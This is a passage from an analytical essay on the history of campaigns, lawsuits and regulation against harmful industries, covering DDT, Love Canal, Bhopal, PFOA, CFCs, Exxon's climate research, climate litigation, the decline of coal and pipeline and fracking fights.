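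EDF also petitioned the federal government to cancel DDT's registration. In December 1970 responsibility for pesticides passed to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose main clients were not farmers. The next month an appeals court ordered the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, to begin cancelling all of DDT's remaining uses. Pesticide law then required the manufacturers to show that DDT was safe enough to stay on sale. After seven months of testimony, the hearing examiner concluded in April 1972 that the essential uses should continue. Ruckelshaus also studied the reports of two expert commissions, according to *Early history of EPA* (2015), and overruled the examiner in June.

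His order exempted public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports, according to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). It also came after American use of DDT had already fallen from a peak of 80 million pounds in 1959 to 13 million in 1971. *This Day in History* attributes that fall partly to insect resistance, better pesticides and public concern. The cancellation itself therefore removed about a sixth of the peak amount. Carson and EDF also contributed to the earlier fall, but nobody knows how much.

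### Love Canal and the Superfund law

From 1942 to 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped about 21,000 tons of toxic waste in an unfinished canal at Niagara Falls, New York. Kleiman recounts in *Love Canal* that the company then covered the site with clay and sold it to the local school board. The deed mentioned the buried chemicals and disclaimed liability for any injury. The board built an elementary school there, and about 800 family homes went up nearby.

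In 1976 the *Niagara Gazette* reported that chemicals from the Love Canal dump were seeping into basements. Lois Gibbs, who lived in the neighbourhood, paid little attention until her five-year-old son began having seizures, according to National Geographic. In 1978 she read Michael Brown's later reports in the paper, realised that her son's school stood on the dump, and went door to door with a petition to close it. The Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight Love Canal* (2022) reports that official tests found 82 chemical compounds, at least 11 of them carcinogens. That August the state closed the school and offered to buy the houses nearest the canal. Gibbs organised a homeowners' association for the families the offer left out.

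The Love Canal families could not prove that the waste had made them ill. Gibbs and a cancer researcher, Beverly Paigen, surveyed the neighbourhood and found illnesses clustered along old stream beds, but the state dismissed the survey. In May 1980 the EPA announced that 11 of 36 residents tested had damaged chromosomes. The study lacked a proper control group and other scientists soon discounted it, but it frightened residents, who kept two EPA officials inside the association's office for several hours. Two days later President Carter, who was running for re-election, agreed to relocate the families. *Love Canal*, a history by CHEJ, the organisation Gibbs later founded, reports that 833 households were relocated. Hardly anyone had mobilised in Doug McAdam's sample of towns facing risky energy projects. Love Canal residents, by contrast, already had the waste in their basements and had learned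 from a newspaper what it was.

Congress passed the Superfund law that December. It lets the EPA order the companies that dumped waste, the firms that carried it and the owners of the site to clean up the site, or do the work itself and sue them for the cost. The agency does not have to prove that anyone was careless or fell ill, and the law covers past dumping even if it was legal at the time. A tax on oil and chemical raw materials went into a fund for sites whose polluters had disappeared. The tax lapsed in 1995, so ordinary taxpayers covered more of the cost until Congress revived the tax in 2021 and 2022. Hooker's parent company, Occidental, paid the state and federal governments about $227 million in the 1990s, and the EPA took Love Canal off the Superfund list in 2004.

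Campaigners can still use the law. On 18 August 2026 judges upheld the EPA's decision to list two more chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances under it. *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA's PFAS hazardous designation* (Quinn, 2026) reports that landfill operators were among those who had sued, because they feared liability for waste that other companies had made.

### Bhopal and the register of toxic releases

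On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. At least 3,800 people died, and estimates that count later deaths are several times higher. A safety team from the American parent company had warned in 1982 that toxic gas could escape. Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist, began publishing warnings the same year, but officials ignored them. Press reports had helped to move families out of Love Canal, but they had no such effect in Bhopal, where the company had strong political connections and nobody had organised the neighbours.

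Union Carbide made the same gas at Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of a different chemical sent more than a hundred people to hospital in August 1985. Unions and environmental groups had already won right-to-know laws, which require companies to disclose hazards, in Philadelphia in 1981 and New Jersey in 1983, so they had a tested proposal ready when Congress became interested. In 1986 Congress passed a national version that created the Toxics Release Inventory.

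A plant must report to the inventory if it belongs to a covered industry, employs the equivalent of at least ten full-time workers, and exceeds the annual threshold for a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds made or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in some other way. The plant reports how many pounds it released into the air, water and land, and how much it sent elsewhere. The EPA publishes the figures for each plant. The law does not limit how much a plant may release.

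Publication can still change behaviour, because it gives people information they would never have gathered themselves. Neighbours can see which plant to complain about, reporters can rank the worst polluters, and investors can spot companies that may face lawsuits or clean-up costs. Some managers also saw a total for their own company for the first time. In 1988, as the first figures were coming out, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90 percent within about four years. Share prices and reported releases both fell after publication, though statistical study is needed to tell how much of that the inventory caused.

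The inventory counts releases in pounds, which is a poor measure of danger because an ounce of one substance can do more harm than a ton of another. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a company can improve its figures by switching to a chemical that is not on the list. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) reports that Congress added 172 PFAS, the family that includes PFOA, only in December 2019. For more than thirty years before that, factories did not have to report their releases of some of the most persistent chemicals they handled.

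The people of Bhopal gained nothing from the American law. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each person who filed a claim.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act and PFOA

Unlike pesticide makers, the makers of most other chemicals did not have to defend their products. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left some 62,000 chemicals on the market without testing. The EPA could demand tests only if it already had evidence of possible harm, which was often what the tests would have supplied. The agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but an appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown that a ban was the "least burdensome" remedy. Rich (2016) counted only five chemicals that the EPA had restricted under the act in forty years. Later in 2016, Congress strengthened the law and required the agency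 to review chemicals already in use.

PFOA, also known as C8, was one of the chemicals that escaped attention. It belongs to the PFAS group, often called "forever chemicals" because they barely break down in the environment or the body. DuPont began buying PFOA from 3M in 1951 to make the non-stick coating Teflon near Parkersburg, West Virginia. It released PFOA into the Ohio River and put 7,100 tons of contaminated sludge in a landfill beside Wilbur Tennant's farm, where his cattle began to die.

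Tennant found his lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. Bilott normally defended chemical companies in Superfund cases, so he knew how they kept their records. He sued DuPont in 1999, and when a court ordered the company to hand over its documents about PFOA, he received more than 110,000 pages. Rich reports that they showed DuPont's researchers had found enlarged livers in rats and rabbits in 1961. The company knew by 1984 that PFOA was in the local water supply. In 1991 it set an internal safety limit of one part per billion for drinking water, found three times that level in one district's water, and did not disclose this.

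Gaber and colleagues compared 39 of the documents with published research. A 1970 memo described the chemical as "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1981 two babies born to a small group of exposed workers had eye defects. Two cases were too few to prove a cause, but DuPont moved women away from the chemical while telling staff that it knew of no evidence of birth defects. The researchers conclude that the companies relied more on silence than on the tobacco industry's tactic of manufacturing doubt. This is plausible, since nobody outside the companies was asking questions they had to answer. But 39 documents that passed through a plaintiff's lawyer are weak evidence of what the companies did not do. The companies were also not completely silent, since 3M's medical director reported in a journal in 1980 that workers had fluorochemicals in their blood.

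The Tennants settled in 2001. Bilott meanwhile sent regulators a 972-page letter with the evidence, and a court refused DuPont's request to stop him from sharing it with the government. The 1976 act did contain one useful provision, a duty to report substantial risks, and the EPA accused DuPont of breaking it. In 2005 the company agreed to pay about $16.5 million, the agency's largest administrative penalty at the time. According to Gaber and colleagues, this was less than 2 percent of DuPont's yearly revenue from PFOA.

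#### A settlement that paid for the missing science

Bilott next sued for everyone whose water contained PFOA. The government did not regulate the chemical, and no study had shown what it did to people who drank it. He therefore chose West Virginia's courts, which let people exposed to a toxin claim the cost of medical tests before they fell ill. Meanwhile, DuPont worked with state officials to replace its limit of 1 part per billion with a limit of 150 parts per billion.

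DuPont settled in 2004 for 107 million dollars. Under the terms described in *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009), it would filter the water of six districts, pay the class 70 million dollars, and fund three independent epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, to decide whether PFOA had a "probable link" to any disease. Both sides took a risk, because residents could sue for any illness the panel linked to PFOA but gave up that right for any illness it did not.

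The lawyers used the money to recruit residents for the research, paying each $150 for answering a health questionnaire and another $250 for giving blood. Within 13 months, 69,030 people took part. Their average blood level of PFOA was about six times the national average. The panel estimated each person's past exposure from the blood tests and from records of the plant's emissions and of where people had lived. It then checked whether disease was more common among people with higher exposure.

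By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. "Probable" meant more likely than not, the civil court standard, which is looser than the one scientists usually apply. All three panel members co-wrote a later review of the findings, *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health* (Steenland, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020). It found that the association with cholesterol had held up well, though without a matching rise in heart disease. The evidence on the two cancers was still supportive but not definitive, and the evidence on thyroid disease had weakened. The legal settlement had produced some of the best data in the world on PFOA, but it had also fixed the legal consequences before the science was settled.

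More than 3,500 residents then sued over their illnesses. The courts began with bellwether trials, test cases that help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth. A jury awarded the first plaintiff, a survivor of kidney cancer, $1.6 million. At four trials a year, the rest would have taken almost 900 years. But after losing more cases, DuPont and Chemours, the company DuPont had created to take over its chemicals business, settled all the claims in 2017 for $670.7 million, or about $190,000 a person before legal fees.

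The public suppliers of drinking water won much larger sums. 3M agreed to pay them 10 billion to 12.5 billion dollars over 13 years (Fortune, 2023), and DuPont and two companies spun off from it agreed to pay 1.18 billion. On 7 August 2026 a judge approved settlements with New Jersey nominally worth more than 2.5 billion. According to Stempel, reporting for Reuters, almost half of that is a fund to clean up the DuPont companies' own former sites, and the cash payments run over 25 years. The DuPont companies must also set aside 475 million in case they go bankrupt or fail to do the cleanup. 3M says it stopped making all PFAS in 2025, so it reduced its output as well as paying.

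#### Drinking-water limits in 2026

In April 2024 the EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water. They allow four parts per trillion of PFOA or PFOS; DuPont's secret 1991 limit was 250 times higher. The National Law Review reports that the agency also set limits of ten parts per trillion for three related chemicals and regulated certain mixtures.

The 2024 rule gave water suppliers until April 2029 to meet the limits. In May 2026 the EPA proposed to let suppliers that ask for more time wait until 2031 to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS, and to withdraw all the others. It argues that the previous administration skipped a required step when it set those other limits. The agency planned to complete both changes before the end of 2026. Suppliers and industry groups are also challenging the 2024 rule in court. In January 2026 the judges rejected the EPA's request to strike out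 the limits it wants to withdraw, and in March they rejected its request to put that part of the case on hold. They heard argument on 18 September 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health.

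Consumers began buying fewer spray cans without waiting for the evidence. The cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and shoppers could buy roll-on deodorants or pump sprays instead. In 1975, after sales had fallen, the makers of Johnson Wax announced that they would drop CFCs from their products. The US government banned nearly all CFC aerosols in 1978, partly under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The ban was one of the few restrictions ever imposed under the act. By then many manufacturers had switched to propellants that cost less.

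CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioning and foam, and growth in those uses soon made up for the drop in spray cans. DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives were more expensive than CFCs. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental law group, sued the EPA in 1984 and obtained a timetable for deciding on further rules. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

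In 1986 DuPont backed international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It had several reasons to change sides: the science had become stronger, unilateral American rules would have favoured its European rivals, and a worldwide limit would let it sell patented replacements at a higher price. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halving CFC production and use by the end of the century. In March 1988, after a scientific panel had found ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs entirely. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, with a fund to help poorer countries pay for it, and every UN member state has joined the protocol.

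The boycott forced companies to change quickly where substitutes were already available. For other uses of CFCs, DuPont's ability to profit from a ban seems to have mattered at least as much as public pressure. The ban suited the largest producer, which fits George Stigler's theory that industries shape regulation for their own benefit, but it also protected the ozone layer.

### How long it took

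| Case | Earliest warning | Constraint | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT | 1945: US government biologists | 1972: most US uses end (rule) | 27 |
| Love Canal | 1953: Hooker's deed of sale | 1980: Superfund (rule) | 27 |
| Bhopal | 1982: Union Carbide's safety inspection | 1986: Toxics Release Inventory (disclosure) | 4 |
| PFOA | 1961: DuPont's animal tests | 2004: class settlement (payment) | 43 |
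| | | 2024: US drinking-water limits (rule) | 63 |
| CFCs | 1974: university chemists | 1978: US aerosol ban (rule) | 4 |
| | | 1987: Montreal Protocol (rule) | 13 |

Only the starting dates for Love Canal, Bhopal and PFOA come from inside a company. The earliest clear warnings about DDT and CFCs came from outside scientists. The dates also reflect different levels of knowledge. Enlarged livers in rats in 1961 gave DuPont good reason to investigate PFOA, but did not show that the company's neighbours would get cancer.

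PFOA took the longest to constrain, and for most of that time the company held nearly all the evidence. Opponents of CFCs could begin in 1974 because the case against them had been published in a scientific journal. The response to Bhopal was quick because thousands of people died in one night. Five cases that all ended in some constraint can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that it matters a great deal who can test a product. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, as chemists could test CFCs, but they can't test a model that a company uses only internally, which makes it closer to PFOA.

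### Banned chemicals and their close relatives

A company that has to stop using one chemical often replaces it with a very similar one. Researchers call this "regrettable substitution" when the replacement turns out to be as harmful, or when nobody has tested it properly. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* explains that a chemical with a similar structure is attractive because it usually does the same job in the same factory, with little new equipment or product testing. The similar structure also means that it may well do similar damage in the body.

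Farmers have switched pesticides several times, and each replacement has raised its own safety concerns. *Development and child health in a world of synthetic chemicals* points out that DDT was itself a welcome replacement for highly toxic arsenic compounds. After 1972 many cotton farmers turned to organophosphates, which break down faster than DDT but are far more poisonous to the workers who spray them. When the government restricted some organophosphates, manufacturers expanded two other classes of insecticide. *Project TENDR*, a consensus statement by scientists and health professionals, warns that these may also threaten the developing brain.

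Consumer pressure can lead to the same result without a ban. After shoppers became worried about bisphenol A (BPA), a plastics ingredient that can interfere with hormones, and asked for products without it, manufacturers switched to related chemicals such as bisphenol S. *Bisphenol S and F* reports that some paper sold as "BPA-free" contains bisphenol S.

Hydrofluorocarbons partly replaced CFCs. They don't deplete the ozone layer, but they can trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In this case, the members of the Montreal Protocol could address the problem because they already met regularly and could add substances to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. In 2016 they agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons as well.

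American law has no comparable routine for PFAS. When 3M stopped making PFOA, DuPont built a factory in North Carolina to produce its own. It later switched to a related chemical, GenX. In 2021 the EPA set a safe daily dose for GenX that was lower than the one it was then using for PFOA. Some 200 scientists signed a statement in 2015 asking governments to treat PFAS as a family and permit only essential uses, but the 2024 drinking-water rule covered just six of the thousands that exist. GenX is one of the six, and Water Finance & Management's *EPA extends PFAS compliance deadline in new proposals* lists it among the chemicals whose limits the EPA now proposes to withdraw.

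## Fossil fuels: investigations, climate lawsuits and campaigns against projects

By 2015 opponents of the oil companies had evidence much like the papers that had damaged the cigarette makers and DuPont. It showed that company scientists had described a danger in private and that the company had later cast doubt on it in public. Opponents have achieved far less with this evidence. The cigarette companies pay US states every year and 3M has stopped making PFAS, but no American city or state has won damages from an oil company over climate change, and the United States pumps far more oil than it did in 2015. Campaigns against single projects, such as a power plant or a pipeline, have a better record.

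### What Exxon's scientists forecast

In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's managers that people were most likely to change the climate through carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The public learned of his warning in September 2015, when InsideClimate News, a small nonprofit news site, published *Exxon’s Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels’ Role in Global Warming Decades Ago*, the first of nine articles. Its reporters had spent eight months interviewing former employees and officials and reading hundreds of pages of internal documents. They concluded that Exxon had cut back its carbon dioxide research in the late 1980s and then worked for decades to cast doubt on its own scientists' findings.

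A month later the Los Angeles Times and journalists from Columbia University published a separate investigation. They had found papers in a Calgary museum that holds the records of Exxon's Canadian affiliate, and in a university collection in Texas. Columbia Magazine's *What Exxon Knew* reports that the company studied how to protect its rigs and pipelines from rising seas, and how it might gain from melting Arctic ice, while publicly insisting that the research was too flawed to justify limits on emissions.

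The reporters did this without a lawsuit. But Exxon's documents revealed less than DuPont's files on PFOA, because university and government scientists had published the same conclusions about warming. Exxon's own scientists had published them too, and the company bases its defence on that. It accused the reporters of cherry-picking, put some of the documents online and told critics, "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind."

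In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017), two historians of science at Harvard, sorted 187 ExxonMobil documents into internal papers, peer-reviewed articles, other publications, and "advertorials", the opinion pieces the company paid to run in the *New York Times*. One author coded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that warming is real and caused by people. Both coded a random sample of 36 and agreed about nine times in ten. They excused doubts that were reasonable at the time, such as doubts about the human cause in anything written before 1996. Of the documents that took a position, 80 percent of the internal papers and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed articles acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, and 81 percent expressed doubt.

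One weakness of this comparison is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, so the study partly compared what Exxon knew with what Mobil advertised. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, looked at more advertorials, treated the companies separately and concluded that each had misled the public.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) later tested the company's private forecasts. It took 16 temperature projections from 12 company documents dated 1977 to 2003 and compared the warming each predicted per decade with the warming later recorded. Ten of the 16 (63 percent) agreed with the record within the margin of error, and four of the six that missed had predicted too little warming. Several projections were high and low versions of the same graph. If each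 graph or table counts once, 10 of 12 (83 percent) agreed, so the study's headline figure is that 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate.

The researchers also gave each projection a score:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of assuming no warming at all)

A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero. Exxon's own models averaged 72 percent. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38 to 66 percent.

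These numbers are strong evidence that Exxon's scientists understood the problem as well as anyone did, but weaker evidence that its executives were certain of it. A forecast can turn out right even if its readers had good reason to hesitate, and an internal document from 1982 stated that there was not yet unambiguous evidence of warming. Five of the 12 documents were also published papers. Two of the study's authors disclose that they had advised plaintiffs suing the industry. Still, by 2000 early uncertainty was no longer an excuse. That year Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody understood the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although Exxon's scientists had been making them for two decades.

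### New York's loss and Boulder's wait

The Goldsmith Awards, which honour investigative reporting, credit the InsideClimate News series with prompting New York's attorney general to investigate Exxon. The state sued in 2018 under the Martin Act, a securities law that lets it prove fraud without proving intent. It alleged that Exxon told investors it planned for a high future cost of carbon emissions while using lower figures internally. The case was no longer about what Exxon had known in 1977. In December 2019, after a trial without a jury, a judge ruled for Exxon, which paid nothing and made no changes. He found that the state had not shown that the alleged misstatements would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and no investor had testified to being misled. He added that he was deciding a securities case and was not absolving Exxon of responsibility for climate change.

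Cities, counties and states have sued on a theory closer to that of the tobacco suits, that the seller of a harmful product should pay the public costs of the harm. They use state law because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Clean Air Act rules out federal nuisance suits over greenhouse gases. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018. *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) lists nuisance, trespass, conspiracy and unjust enrichment among their claims.

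Eight years later the suit has not reached trial. The companies first fought over which court should hear it, then argued that federal law overrides it. Colorado's supreme court rejected that argument 5–2 in 2025, according to Courthouse News, but the US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard the case on 5 October 2026. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that the companies argued first that the structure of the Constitution stops a state from applying its law to pollution that crosses its borders. Several justices doubted this, and Elena Kagan asked what text supported it. The companies also argued that the Clean Air Act preempts the suit. This argument may do better, since Brett Kavanaugh spoke of a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about interstate pollution.

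Boulder's lawyer told the justices that the case was about deception, not emissions. Much depends on whether they agree, because states have always policed fraud. Kagan compared the deception claims to the suits against tobacco and opioid makers, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, argues that such suits make state courts regulators of a global problem. Treating the case as one about deception also makes causation harder to prove. Boulder would have to show that people burned more oil because the companies misled them, and that the extra oil made its fires and floods worse. This is harder to show for oil than for tobacco, because smokers who learned the truth in 1990 could try to quit, while drivers still had to get to work.

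The court may also decide that it took the case too early. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in an oil company, did not take part, and a 4–4 tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place. The decision should come before summer 2027, according to CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026). More than two dozen similar claims depend on it, according to Kusnetz's *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026). In the month before the argument, Republicans in Congress introduced bills to protect the industry from such suits. Cigarette makers sought similar protection in 1997 but did not get it.

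So far these suits have had no visible effect on how much oil anyone produces, though they may move share prices on the day of a ruling. They have also brought out few documents. Minnesota's tobacco suit brought out many because it reached discovery, which the oil companies have prevented in most of the climate cases.

### Courts that went further

Some judges have ordered cuts in emissions. In 2015 a Dutch court ruled for Urgenda, an environmental foundation that had sued the Dutch government with almost 900 citizens. The government was on course to cut emissions by at most 17 percent between 1990 and 2020, and the court ordered it to cut them by at least 25 percent. The Dutch supreme court upheld the order in December 2019, finding that dangerous climate change threatens the rights to life and to private and family life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

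The government closed a coal plant in Amsterdam several years early and limited how much the other coal plants could burn. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25 percent below 1990 levels, but the pandemic had cut traffic and industrial activity that year, and emissions rose again in 2021. Urgenda is still the best example of a climate suit that reduced fuel burning, though nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the ruling rather than the pandemic.

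Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, then used a similar argument against a company. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45 percent by 2030, compared with 2019. The court based the order on the duty of care in Dutch civil law, which it interpreted in light of human rights. The order included the emissions of Shell's customers, which make up most of the total, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce those.

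An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific basis for assigning any particular percentage cut to one company. It also reasoned that an order about customers' emissions would achieve nothing, because Shell could stop reselling other producers' fuel and a competitor would sell it instead. Milieudefensie has taken the case to the Dutch supreme court. While the 2021 order stood, Shell weakened one of its climate targets and dropped another. It also sold its Texas shale fields to ConocoPhillips for $9.5 billion, which reduced Shell's reported emissions even though the wells kept producing.

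In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged a state ban on agencies considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as mines and power plants. They relied on the state constitution's guarantee of "a clean and healthful environment". A judge struck down the ban in 2023 after the first full US trial on a constitutional climate claim, and the state's supreme court agreed 6–1 in December 2024. But the reviews only inform permit decisions, and in 2025 the legislature passed laws that let agencies count a project's direct emissions but bar them from refusing a permit because of a review's findings. In the terms used for the other industries, the plaintiffs won a disclosure, but no mine or power plant closed.

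### Beyond Coal and the price of gas

In the early 2000s American power companies planned well over a hundred new coal plants. The Sierra Club, a large environmental group, set out to stop them one at a time. Its Beyond Coal campaign sent lawyers and local organisers to challenge air permits and to argue before the state commissions that set electricity prices. At these hearings the lawyers often said little about the climate and argued that coal was a bad deal for customers. In 2011 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, gave the campaign $50 million, and it began trying to close existing plants as well. The Sierra Club says that it and its allies blocked more than 180 proposed plants and helped to retire more than 300 of about 530 existing ones.

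During the same years drillers learned to extract gas from shale, and gas became very cheap. These are US government figures:

| Year | Gas price (dollars per million BTU) | Coal's share of US electricity | Gas's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 8.9 | 48% | 21% |
| 2012 | 2.8 | 37% | 30% |
| 2016 | 2.5 | 30% | 34% |
| 2020 | 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 2024 | 2.2 | 15% | 43% |

The economists John Coglianese, Todd Gerarden and James Stock estimated that the falling price of gas relative to coal explains 92 percent of the decline in American coal production from 2008 to 2016, and environmental rules 6 percent. On that account, the market caused most of the decline for which the campaign took credit.

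The estimate doesn't settle the matter because it starts in 2008, when gas was expensive, and some of the campaign's most important victories came earlier. In 2007 a Kansas official refused an air permit for two large coal units because of their carbon dioxide emissions, and the investors buying the Texas utility TXU agreed with environmental groups to drop eight of its eleven planned coal plants. A coal plant that opened in 2010 might have run until 2050. Cheap gas can't explain either decision, because gas was still expensive in 2007, although rising construction costs may have played a part.

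Cheap gas also doesn't close a coal plant by itself in states where a commission sets prices. There the utility can usually charge its customers for the cost of the plant plus a profit, even if gas would be cheaper, unless somebody persuades the commission to refuse. The Sierra Club's lawyers persuaded commissions to do so, and cheap gas was their best argument. The table fits this account fairly well. Most of the fall in the gas price was over by 2012, but coal lost more than half of its remaining share in the next twelve years. Old age, pollution rules and cheaper wind and solar power also contributed, so how much the campaign mattered is a guess. I think it deserves some of the credit, but not most of it.

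Gas companies had their own reasons to want coal plants closed. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club took more than 25 million dollars from people connected with the gas industry, mainly at the driller Chesapeake Energy, and spent it on its Beyond Coal campaign. It stopped accepting the money in 2010, when its members were beginning to fight gas wells.

### Keystone XL and New York's town boards

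The Keystone XL pipeline would have carried up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Alberta towards refineries on the Gulf of Mexico. It needed a permit from the president because it crossed the border. In 2011 the police arrested more than 1,200 people at sit-ins outside the White House, and Nebraska ranchers, many of them conservatives, fought the route across their land. President Obama refused the permit in 2015, President Trump granted it in 2017, and President Biden revoked it on his first day in office in 2021. The company abandoned the pipeline that June, 13 years after proposing it. Opponents had delayed the project in the courts and at the state level until a friendlier president took office, though they never won a lasting policy.

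In New York, opposition to fracking, which breaks up shale with high-pressure fluid to release gas, began in town halls. Fracking had spread quickly in neighbouring Pennsylvania, and the documentary *Gasland* (2010) had frightened many people who lived above the same shale. New York had put large-scale fracking on hold in 2008 while it studied the risks. State law appeared to prevent towns from acting because it overrode local laws "relating to the regulation" of the gas industry. Two lawyers, Helen and David Slottje, noticed that this wording might stop towns from controlling how companies drilled but still let them decide where industry could go. They helped towns write zoning laws that excluded drilling altogether.

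Dryden, a town of about 14,000 people, passed such a law in 2011, and a gas company sued. In June 2014 New York's highest court upheld the bans in Dryden and another town, Middlefield, by 5 to 2. More than 170 municipalities had passed bans or moratoria by then. In December the state announced that it would prohibit large-scale fracking. Its health commissioner cited unresolved risks, and its environment commissioner said local bans and other restrictions had already put about 63 percent of the main shale area off limits. The towns had therefore made the statewide ban easier for the governor by reducing the amount of gas the state would give up.

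States overturned some local bans. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking in November 2014, and the state legislature cancelled the ban within seven months. Colorado's supreme court struck down two local restrictions in 2016.

### Why a permit is an easier target than a product

A project such as a pipeline needs approval before it can go ahead. The company needs a yes from each of several agencies, courts or landowners, so opponents only have to prevent one of them from agreeing. A product such as petrol is legal unless a law forbids it, so its opponents have to get a new law passed.

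Delay also hurts a company building a project much more than one already selling a product. Cigarette makers kept earning money while lawsuits dragged on, but a pipeline company pays interest and earns nothing from a pipeline until it opens. The owners of the Atlantic Coast gas pipeline won an important case in the Supreme Court in June 2020 but cancelled the project three weeks later, because other challenges remained and the estimated cost had risen from about 5 billion dollars to 8 billion.

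Customers are also less likely to resist a campaign against a project than one against a product, because drivers notice a petrol tax more than the absence of a new pipeline. In 2016, the federal government refused a permit for a huge coal export terminal in Washington State because it would have damaged the Lummi Nation's fishing grounds. Six months later, the state's voters rejected a carbon tax, and they rejected another in 2018. The legislature did pass a cap on emissions in 2021, so action against a product can succeed, but it took longer and needed majority support across the state.

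Opponents of a project need the permit decision to stay with people they can influence. In 2023 Congress ordered federal agencies to approve the Mountain Valley gas pipeline and barred most courts from reviewing the approvals. The pipeline opened a year later. Residents who seek moratoria on data centres have the same advantages as pipeline opponents, but lawmakers could likewise take the decision away from the officials those residents can influence.

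### Energy Transfer's suit against Greenpeace

Companies have also sued their opponents. In 2016 and 2017, thousands of people joined the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe in protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in North Dakota. They failed to stop the pipeline, which has carried oil since 2017. Its developer, Energy Transfer, still sued Greenpeace, first under federal racketeering law. After a judge dismissed that case, the company sued again in a North Dakota state court.

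In March 2025 a jury found that Greenpeace had incited illegal acts against the company and published false statements about it, and awarded the company about 667 million dollars. KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) reports that the judge cut the award to 345 million dollars and, on 2 November 2026, refused a new trial. The reduced award is many times what Greenpeace's American organisation raises in a year. Greenpeace is appealing to the state's supreme court.

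Greenpeace calls the case a SLAPP, a "strategic lawsuit against public participation", intended to silence critics by exhausting them. It argues that Indigenous people led the protests, and that many jurors in a county dependent on the energy industry had bad memories of the protests. Energy Transfer replies that a jury heard the evidence and was unanimous. A committee of lawyers who watched the whole trial found it fundamentally unfair, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace’s rights to a fair trial, lawyers say* (2026). The committee is hardly neutral, since its members include Steven Donziger, who spent years fighting Chevron. Greenpeace International has countersued in the Netherlands. In August the North Dakota judge ordered it to withdraw any claim in the Dutch case that the American suit lacked a legal basis.

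Whatever the outcome of the appeal, the case has made it riskier for a large organisation to support protests that it doesn't control. State legislatures have added to the risk. In 2017 Oklahoma made trespassing to damage a pipeline a serious crime and allowed fines of up to a million dollars for organisations that conspire with the trespassers. More than a dozen states followed with similar laws. A small group of neighbours has little money to lose in such a case, but it often relies on national organisations for lawyers and publicity.

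### Whether blocked projects cut supply or moved it

If one company can't sell a barrel of oil, the price rises slightly, which encourages other producers to pump more and buyers to use less. The real cut in consumption for each blocked barrel is therefore less than one:

real cut = buyers' response ÷ (buyers' response + other producers' response)

Each response is the percentage change in quantity for a 1 percent change in price. If the two responses are equal, other producers replace half of each blocked barrel, and total production falls by the other half.

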